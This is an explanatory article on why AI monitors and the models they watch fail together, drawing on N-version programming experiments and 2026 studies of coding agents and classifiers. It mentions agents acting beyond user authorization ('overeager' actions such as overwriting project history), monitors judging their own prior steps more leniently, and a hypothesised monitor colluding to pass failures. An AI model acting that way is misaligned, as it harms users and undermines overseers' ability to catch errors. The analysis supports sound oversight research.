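# Correlated failure between AI monitors and the systems they supervise

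## How a monitor and the model it watches can fail together

An AI monitor is a model, program or person that checks the answers or actions of an AI system, called the monitored model, and can flag or block them. Developers use monitors because AI systems now produce more work than people can read, and because some actions, such as deleting files or sending data to an outside server, can do harm before anyone has reviewed them. A monitor is useful only if it catches the failures that the monitored model makes. A monitor that is itself a language model may miss some of these failures, because the two models may have learned from much the same text by much the same methods, and may therefore fail in the same cases.

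Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug. The agent writes a patch (a set of edits to the program). A second model reads the patch, along with the request and perhaps some of the surrounding code, and reports any problems it finds. If it reports none, the patch moves closer to release, sometimes without a person reading it.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes such a process at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before anyone else looks at a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the edits without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote them. Several agents then search the change for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems.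 Unresolved findings block the change. A classifier decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. But engineers revert a change only when someone notices a fault, so the lower revert rate doesn't show how many faults passed every layer of review.

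The developer paddo objected in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that every model reviewing code in this process is Claude. Paddo's own logs record 51 occasions when a second model reviewed changes that Claude had already passed, and on 29 of them it found a serious bug. These records come from one developer and include no comparison in which Claude reviewed the same changes again, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from reviewing a second time.

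*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This verification removes false alarms, but it cannot catch a bug that the tool missed, because the person checks only the flags. Full manual review could catch it, and 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. However, 58% said that they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

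Other monitors check an agent's actions as it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews the agent's commands before they run and blocks the dangerous ones. It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026, and Anthropic announced that it would also be the default in most Claude apps from late October. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable Auto-review mode. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an overview from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and the messages agents send each other.

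### Misses and the conditional miss rate

A failure is an output or action of the monitored model that is wrong or harmful by the standard of its task. A patch that leaves the bug in place is a failure, and so is a command that deletes files the user wanted to keep. A miss occurs when the monitor passes an output that is in fact a failure. An undetected failure requires both events: the monitored model fails and the monitor misses it. Its probability is

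P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × P(miss | failure).

The last term, the conditional miss rate, is the share of this particular monitored model's failures that the monitor misses. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the failures come from this particular model.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of its tasks, and its monitor misses 10% of failures in general. A developer who multiplies these rates would estimate that 0.2% of tasks end in an undetected failure. In 10,000 tasks, the model would fail 200 times and the monitor would miss 20 of those failures. But if the monitor misses 60% of this particular model's failures, 120 go undetected, and the true rate is 1.2%, six times the estimate.

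Both miss rates can be correct for the same monitor. The general rate comes from a test set that mixes many kinds of failure, such as bugs that testers planted, errors by other models, and old mistakes by human programmers. If a tenth of the set resembles the monitored model's own failures, and the monitor misses 60% of that tenth and about 4% of everything else, its general miss rate is about 10%. In deployment, the monitor faces only the monitored model's own failures, and it misses 60% of them. Conversely, if a monitor happens to be strong where the monitored model is weak, its conditional miss rate will be lower than its general one, and the developer will have underrated it.

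Published figures for deployed monitors show how much the miss rate depends on the failures in the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The gap is a reason to distrust any single figure, but it does not measure how strongly the agent's and classifier's errors are correlated, because the two sets contain different kinds of failure and a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set of real actions also includes only those that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards, so it omits failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic later reported a miss rate of 7% on synthetic attacks, after the testing company Apollo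 Research had helped to strengthen the classifier, and warned readers not to take this as the rate on real traffic.

The same company also compared the classifier with human reviewers, and the results show how often people catch what the classifier misses, although this comparison involves two monitors rather than a monitor and the model it watches. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937. If the testers had been equally likely to stop the commands the classifier caught and the ones it missed, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 it missed, but they stopped 6. A reviewer as attentive as these testers would therefore catch about 5% of the dangerous commands that got past the classifier, less than half the overall rate of 13.6%. Some dangerous commands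 may look harmless to both people and classifiers.

### Three causes of joint failure

The simplest cause is a shared gap in knowledge or skill. For example, a coding agent and the model reviewing its work may both have learned how a library function behaved before it changed last month. If the agent writes a patch that relies on the old behavior, the reviewer will miss the error however carefully it reads the patch, because it doesn't know that the function changed.

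There is good evidence that models share such gaps. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents wrote 48 working programs to one specification. Two or more of the programs failed on 429 of the test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. Failures overlapped less between programs from different models than between programs from the same model, but programs from different models still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

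The gap can be in judgment as well as in factual knowledge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger, for instance that a command would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. An overeager agent makes a very similar mistake when it takes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite that history. Anthropic's figures are not enough to determine whether this comes from something the two models have in common or from requests that would mislead any reader.

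A monitor can also fail by applying a softer standard to familiar work or its own work, even when it has the knowledge to judge that work correctly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier step than when the identical action appears in a new context. Since the action is the same, ignorance cannot explain the difference. Deliberate coordination, in which a monitor recognizes a failure but passes it to serve an aim it shares with the monitored model, is a hypothesis about more capable systems. Khullar and colleagues consider it unlikely to have the same causes as the bias they measured.

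A knowledge gap and leniency need different remedies. The fresh context in the Claude Code process removes the conversational cue that produces leniency in the experiments of Khullar and colleagues. It does not close a knowledge gap, because the second agent has the same knowledge as the first. To close the gap, the monitor needs information the monitored model lacked, such as the library's current documentation or the result of running the program.

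### N-version programming, the precedent

Engineers met a similar problem long before language models. They protected hardware by duplicating it. If one component wore out, an identical spare took over, and the two rarely wore out at the same time. Duplicating a program does not protect against its design faults, because every copy contains them. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp cite the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as an example. The rocket tracked its motion with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software. The active one shut down when a number grew too large for its software to handle. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

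Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, without contact. The versions run side by side on every input, and a vote decides which output the system uses. The hope is that versions developed separately will fail on different inputs, so that whenever one is wrong the others outvote it. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes rules for isolating the teams and requirements for diversity, both meant to make the teams' work as independent as possible.

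How much reliability the method promises depends on how literally one takes "independent". *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) separates two assumptions. The weaker is that separate teams will make different mistakes, which makes coincident failures (two or more versions failing on the same input) less likely. The stronger is that failures are statistically independent, so the probability of versions A and B failing together is the product of their separate failure probabilities, P(A) × P(B). Under this assumption, if each version fails once in 1,000 runs, two will fail together once in a million. A vote among three such versions can go wrong only when at least two fail at once, about three times in a million. The idea is appealing because no team could reach that level by testing a single program a little harder. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson,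 separately written programs failed on the same inputs too often for the strong assumption to hold. Theorists had already shown that this will happen whenever some inputs are harder than others for every team.

Engineers have nevertheless used diverse software where failures have serious consequences, including in railway signaling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. The Airbus design that Bishop describes closely resembles an AI model paired with a monitor. One computer monitors another that runs different software, and if their results diverge by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over.

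N-version programming is the natural precedent for AI monitoring. A company that uses a second model to check a coding agent rarely knows in advance on which tasks either will fail. It relies on the models' separate origins to make joint failures less likely, as the sponsors of N-version software relied on separate teams. From the late 1970s onwards, researchers tested whether separate teams had this effect in experiments with known correct answers, and the larger experiments ran enough inputs to count joint failures directly. Few companies that deploy AI monitors can do this, because they do not know the correct answer to most of the tasks they hand over.

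The main difference is that a version does the whole task again, whereas a monitor only judges an output. Comparing versions reveals some errors without any understanding of the task. If there is one right answer and two versions give different outputs, at least one is wrong. Comparison therefore reveals an error even when both versions fail, as long as they fail differently. A monitor has no second answer to compare, so it has to recognize the error itself, and a single miss lets the failure through. In this respect it resembles the acceptance test in a recovery block, a classic design that Nogueira and colleagues mention alongside N-version programming. A recovery block runs one version, tests the result, and turns to an alternative version if the result fails.

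A monitor can catch failures on tasks that it could not have done itself, because running a set of tests is usually much easier than writing the program. But a monitor may also read the monitored model's arguments along with its output and be swayed by them, whereas one version of a program never reads another version's work. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the classifier reads so that it will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". Putting those messages back, together with the results of the agent's commands, made the classifier perform worse on overeager actions.

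For these reasons, a count of coincident failures, such as the 429 that Ron and colleagues report, cannot be used as a conditional miss rate. It measures how often separately written programs get the same input wrong. A model that reviews another's patch may do better than this overlap suggests if the error is easy to spot once written. It may do worse if it accepts a plausible patch containing a mistake it would not have made itself.

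## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Before the mid-1980s, engineers built several N-version systems without measuring whether the versions failed independently. In two earlier experiments, the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they would have missed a mistake that both versions made. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether versions failed independently, using enough programs and inputs for a statistical answer.

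### The launch interceptor experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and checks them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the 15 answers, using rules supplied with the input, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values. A program failed a test if it crashed or got any of these values wrong.

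Knight and Leveson tried to rule out trivial reasons for shared errors. They took a specification that another group had used in an earlier experiment and rewrote it to remove the known ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They emailed their questions, and an answer went to everyone only if the question exposed a general flaw in the specification. All programs used the same supplied function to compare real numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

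Each program then ran on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases in the earlier experiment. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million of these would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, and eight failed on two others.

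Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of version 8's failures. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average. Version 20 was correct on more than 99.9% of all inputs, but as a check on version 8 it would never have supplied the right answer when version 8 was wrong.

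### The test for independence

Independent programs will sometimes fail together by chance, so the question is how many of the 1,255 joint failures chance can explain. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the failure probabilities of the N versions. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

The probability that exactly one version fails is

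P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)],

where each term swaps one version's success for a failure. The remaining probability, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the chance that two or more fail. Over n tests, the expected number of coincident failures is n × P_more. The z-statistic expresses the gap between this number and the observed number K in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)).

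In 1,000,000 tests, Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 coincident failures. They obtained a z-statistic of 100.51, well above their threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence. That value implies about 126 expected coincident failures. In June 2026, the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* recalculated the expected number from the published failure rates and got 127. The post also noted that the normal approximation behind the z-statistic is unreliable for very rare events, but a tenfold excess leaves no doubt that the failures were not independent.

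The test shows that the programs failed together more often than the formula predicts, but not why. One possible reason is that some inputs were harder than others for every programmer. The formula doesn't account for this, because it gives each program the same chance of failing on every input.

### The faults behind the joint failures

The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults, or flaws in the program text, and about half of these involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification told them to compare the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine changes very slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so a computer with limited precision can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but there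 were only eight inputs on which it made more than one of them fail.

More than one programmer also made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the rest of their algorithms differed. The first program failed on every input where the second did.

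In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, which suggests that the students didn't make the same mistakes just because they had the same teachers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

The cosine example shows that programs can share a mistake and still fail mostly on different inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that programs with different mistakes can also fail on the same inputs. Some of the joint failures came from equivalent logical errors, but others came from apparently different errors in different parts of the programs. Certain special cases in the input caused difficulty at several points of the solution,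 so two programmers could go wrong at different steps and both programs would fail on the same input. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such failures.

Two programs may look different, and even contain different bugs, yet fail on the same inputs. Only comparing their behavior on the same inputs, rather than their code, can show whether they fail independently.

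### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, one of the method's two inventors, objected strongly to the study, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they quote the objections and answer them in turn.

Critics mainly objected that the students had not really practiced N-version programming. Avizienis regarded it as a rigorous process, with rules for isolation, communication and documentation, and conjectured that following it would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles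 apart without knowing each other. Programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. The programs were also more reliable than those in the experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for which failure rates were available.

Avizienis and Lyu also cited a later UCLA study in which six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But a vote compares the programs' outputs, not their faults, and Brilliant and colleagues showed that programs with no identical faults can still fail on the same inputs. The UCLA study did not test whether the programs' failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, because it dictated algorithms and intermediate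 results, which left the teams less room to differ.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted the voting system as having failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that the system produces a wrong result only when the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has failed too. The better definition depends on the application. In the railway system around Gothenburg, signals turn red if two programs disagree, so different wrong answers are much less dangerous than identical ones. An aircraft in flight cannot always stop safely when its programs disagree.

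The critics' conjecture that stricter rules reduce joint failures was plausible, but showing it would require comparing two development processes on the same application, which neither side had done. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had studied. Students wrote their programs, as in the UCLA experiments, and the longest was about 1,000 lines.

Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while sets of three that decided by majority failed on 0.004%, a rate about 17 times lower. Based on the individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, the sets would have failed on roughly 0.0001% of inputs, about one-fortieth of the observed rate.

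### The NASA programs

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports another test of this question, using 20 versions of an aerospace application that sixty programmers at four universities developed and certified. The program identifies faulty motion sensors and estimates acceleration from the remaining ones. Knight and Kelly, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors.

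These programs did not fail independently either. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.6% over about 921,000 inputs, and 0.02% for votes among three programs. They describe the development method as closely related to the one used at UCLA, so the result weakens the claim that a more disciplined process would have produced independence.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, looked for the causes of shared failures. Two or more programs failed on 21,545 inputs, and as many as eight failed on the same input. Most of the overlap came from a few unreliable programs, and on 98% of these inputs at least two of the three least reliable programs failed. The total number of shared failures can therefore be misleading about how often a typical pair fails together.

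Walker and Caglayan also classified errors by the misconception behind them. Five programs mishandled the case where four consistency checks between sensors fail at once, which made some of them fail on the same inputs. Unrelated misconceptions also made programs fail together. One team did a calculation in the wrong coordinate system, another assumed that a vector's components stay the same after a small rotation, and a third computed a threshold incorrectly. All three errors tended to surface when the sensors were badly misaligned or the permitted tolerance was small. Two teams left the same estimate unset after a system failure, but this never made their programs fail together.

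These findings agree with those of Brilliant and colleagues on an unrelated application. Working at separate sites was not enough to prevent either kind of overlap. Walker and Caglayan suggested that teams would also need different development and testing methods.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues repeated the launch interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in June 2026. They gave the agents the original specification, 15 worked examples and the number-comparison function. The agents were built on 23 models and ran in five systems, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model had to write separate versions of the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Of the rest, twelve delivered no program in the required form, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four delivered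 one that gave wrong answers.

The agents' programs were generally more reliable than the students'. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests, and the mean was 387 failures per program, compared with about 700 in 1986. But the failures again overlapped. There were 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently (z = 29.20).

Using different programming languages did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. At least two of the Python programs failed on each of 419 inputs, and the count was also 419 for the Rust programs and for the Pascal programs. If failures were independent, the expected counts would be about 24, 5 and 3 respectively. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

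Most of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 1 contains the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 5.05 because they lie almost on a line. If the permitted radius is 2, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit. The Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, so all 419 of their coincident failures involved them.

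Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible sets of three programs and let each set decide by majority. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for sets of three, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The drop in the mean overstates how much voting helped a typical program. One program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, and two correct programs in the same set can outvote it. The other 47 failed 173 times on average, much closer to the mean of 131 after voting. Voting could not remove the circle mistake, because any set with two programs that made it failed on all 419 inputs. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 programs failed together on these inputs and two others failed together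 on the remaining ten. About 31% of all sets of three would then contain at least two of the 18, giving a mean of 130.99, as reported.

None of the accepted programs from Codex failed, so a developer who knew this in advance would have gained nothing measurable from voting. However, the experiment included only one run of each combination and used a single specification. That specification has been public since 1986, so some models may have seen it, or discussions of its difficulties, in training.

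### Was the specification to blame?

Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults in their launch interceptor study came from ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification. Ron and colleagues used the same specification in their own launch interceptor study, but wrote that most of the errors traced back to weaknesses in it.

Their analysis of the faults supports a more limited claim. The condition about the circle is clear enough, and using the circumcircle to check it is wrong. They do find an ambiguity in two other conditions, which concern angles. A program can measure the angle on either side of a corner, and the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. With the supplied comparison function, which allows a small relative error, the two choices sometimes give different answers in borderline cases. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason.

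This problem closely resembles the cosine fault of 1986, which Knight and Leveson blamed on a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to blame the programmer or the specification when the specification is mathematically precise but does not define how to handle rounding. The evidence suggests that the programs were at fault for the more frequent circle mistake.

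Specifications did cause shared faults in other experiments. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that tests of twenty programs found 61 distinct faults, seven of which were common to several versions. Most of the seven were trivial and proper testing would have caught them, but the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Kelly and Avizienis still found 21 related faults when programmers worked from three specifications in different languages, although the same person had written all three. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that isolates the effect of a common specification.

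An AI monitor usually faces the same risk because it reads the same request as the model it monitors. If the request is ambiguous, both may misinterpret it in the same way, even if both are capable of doing the task.

### How much of the benefit of voting survives

A z-statistic shows how confidently one can reject independence, but it grows with the number of tests and does not measure how much the overlap reduces reliability. Nogueira and colleagues (July 2026) measured this reduction directly. The twelve models wrote solutions to each of the 224 problems in five languages, under three prompting strategies: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would, and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

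The study compared pairs of solutions by counting how many tests each had failed. If one solution fails Fᵢ of T tests and the other fails Fⱼ, and their failures are independent, they should both fail FᵢFⱼ/T tests on average. With 30 tests, a solution that fails six and another that fails five should have one failure in common. The overlap was significantly larger than expected for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The comparison treats all tests of the same kind as equally difficult, so some of the overlap may come from tests that almost any program would fail.

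They then let sets of three or five solutions vote, and counted a set as correct only if the majority was right on every test. Their measure of the result, redundancy effectiveness, is

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R_single is the average reliability of the individual solutions, R_vote is the reliability of the vote, and R_independent is the reliability that voting would reach if failures were independent. To calculate R_independent, they take each solution's pass rate, work out the probability that a majority passes one test, and raise that probability to the power of the number of tests. An effectiveness of 1 means the vote was as reliable as it would be if failures were independent, and 0 means it was no more reliable than the average individual solution.

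Voting among three solutions had an effectiveness of 0.43, meaning it captured 43% of the possible gain in reliability, and voting among five had an effectiveness of 0.44. Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single solution to 0.91 with five, but would have reached roughly 0.95 if the solutions had failed independently.

The choice of model mattered most. When one model wrote every solution, effectiveness fell to 0.27 with three votes and 0.24 with five. Using a single programming language reduced it only to 0.37, and using a single prompting strategy reduced it to about 0.41. Asking the same model for a more creative answer therefore probably gives little protection against shared failures.

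However, no pairing of models was as reliable as GPT-OSS alone, which was correct 98% of the time. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, was correct 97% of the time. The most effective pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three votes and 0.69 with five. Effectiveness measures how well a set of programs uses its opportunity to improve, so a set of weak programs can score well and still be less reliable than one strong program.

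Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs that fail differently on a test suite may therefore share a misunderstanding that would make them fail together on other inputs.

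The exact figures may not carry over to current systems, because the study did not use the strongest models available in 2026 and excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for an earlier group of models. Among the models tested, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models than the failures of weak ones did, but several solutions by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

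### From competing programs to monitors

No programmer in these experiments was asked to judge another's work, but the faults suggest which errors a reviewer would catch. One student passed y[i] to a function where y[j] belonged, and the program failed 1,297 times. A careful reviewer can catch this slip without working through the geometry. The forgotten 180-degree case is harder to catch because the existing code looks reasonable and the reviewer has to think of what is missing.

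Reviewers may overlook the same mistakes that several programmers make. Knight and Leveson suspected that testers constructing test data were likely to forget the same cases as programmers. They cite a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. This evidence is closer to a monitor's situation than a count of coincident failures is, but it concerns people and test cases, and how far it applies to a language model reading a patch remains an empirical question.

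Walker and Caglayan came nearest to a calculation for monitors. They compared voting with a recovery block, in which an acceptance check takes the place of a monitor. Suppose the check never rejects a correct output and misses a fraction e of the wrong ones. With three programs, the recovery block fails with probability

q = eP₁ + e(1 − e)P₂ + (1 − e)²P₃,

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that one, two or three randomly chosen programs all fail on the same input. The first term covers a failure of the first program that the check misses. In the second, the check catches the first failure but misses one by the second program. In the last, the check has caught two failures and the third program fails as well, so the system has no correct answer left to give.

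For the NASA programs, P₁ is about 0.0053, P₂ about 0.0004 and P₃ about 0.00004. A vote among three programs fails with probability 3P₂ − 2P₃, or about 0.0011. The recovery block does better than this if the check catches at least 80.5% of failures. That threshold is low partly because the model allows a vote to draw the same faulty program twice. With three different programs from the actual 20, voting performs better, and the check would have to catch more than 90% of failures to compete.

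The first term, eP₁, is the probability of an undetected failure by a single monitored program, and it dominates the result. Here e must be the conditional miss rate for that program. Walker and Caglayan allowed for dependence among the programs but assumed that the check's misses were independent of the programs' failures, which lets a developer use the miss rate from any set of failures. If the check missed 60% of these programs' failures, the formula would give a failure probability of about 0.0033, three times that of voting. Walker and Caglayan wrote that a model without the independence assumption would be "very advantageous".

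## Why separate development does not make failures independent

In the launch interceptor experiment, programs written at universities on opposite sides of the United States failed on the same inputs. Programs can fail together even when nothing connects the programmers, such as a textbook or a flaw in the specification. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that versions written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

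### The difficulty function

In their model, the input is random, and some inputs occur more often than others, as they do when a system is in use. The program is also random. Before a team starts work, nobody knows exactly which program it will write, so Eckhardt and Lee treat development as a random draw from all the programs the team might write. Two teams that work separately make two independent draws from the same population.

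For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on x. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with four possible programs, which a team would write with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Only the second and third programs fail on one of the inputs, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. An input can be difficult in this sense even if it looks simple to the programmers. For example, about 18 of the 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested appear to contain the circle mistake, so θ is nearly 0.4 on the inputs that expose it.

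Now take a single input x. Each program fails on it with probability θ(x). Because the teams worked independently, learning that one program fails on x gives no information about the other, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

On any one known input, then, the two versions do fail independently. In use, however, the input varies. Let E stand for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. One program fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

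P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the prediction under independence, and it is too low by the variance of θ. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.1. A single program fails with probability

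E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.

If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual probability is

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010,

which is more than eight times as high. The reason is that a failure is evidence about the input. When the first program fails, there is a 92% chance that the input was one of the hard ones, and on a hard input the second program fails with probability 0.1. Overall, the second program fails on about 9% of the inputs that the first one gets wrong, compared with 1% of inputs in general.

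The same argument applies outside software. Eckhardt and Lee describe two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

A low failure rate does not bring programs closer to independence. Predictions that assume independence go wrong when the variance of θ is large compared with (E[θ])², even if both are small. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that are all correct on the same 99% or so of inputs, with no input making more than one program in ten fail. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would make them more than 100,000 times rarer, but in their model it makes them only about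 100 times rarer. To get below one failure in a billion runs, a developer would need 17 programs instead of five. On any input where θ is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, and adding programs makes the result worse.

### What isolation can and cannot achieve

The model assumes that the teams do not influence each other and have no common influences that would make their draws dependent. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) gives several reasons to doubt that real projects satisfy this assumption. Developers often have a similar education and use the same reference books, teams may communicate indirectly, and managers send every team the same corrections to the specification.

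These doubts give no reason to expect independent failures, because Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that teams work in perfect isolation and still predicts correlated failures. This weakens Avizienis's side of the dispute over the launch interceptor experiment. His rules for keeping teams apart could at best make each team's program an independent draw from the possible programs, which the model already assumes. To reduce joint failures further, a stricter process would have to make the hard inputs less hard, or make different inputs hard for different teams.

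The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs the teams might have written. A developer cannot use it to calculate the joint failure rate of a particular pair, which can be much higher or lower. For example, two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in Knight and Leveson's data, some voting sets of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Estimating θ even for one input would take many separately written programs.

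The average failure probability can also understate the benefit of a second version. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding one halves the average, but lowers the limit on failure probability that a developer can promise with 99% confidence by a factor of ten. This happens if the better programs share the same faults, while the worse ones have additional faults that differ from program to program. The second version then mainly protects against an unusually bad first one.

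### Two methods with different hard inputs

In the Eckhardt-Lee model, all teams find the same inputs hard because they draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and let one team use method A and the other method B. A method can cover anything from the programming language to the testing procedure. Requiring teams to use different methods is called forced diversity.

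Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a single input x the two programs still fail independently, so both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

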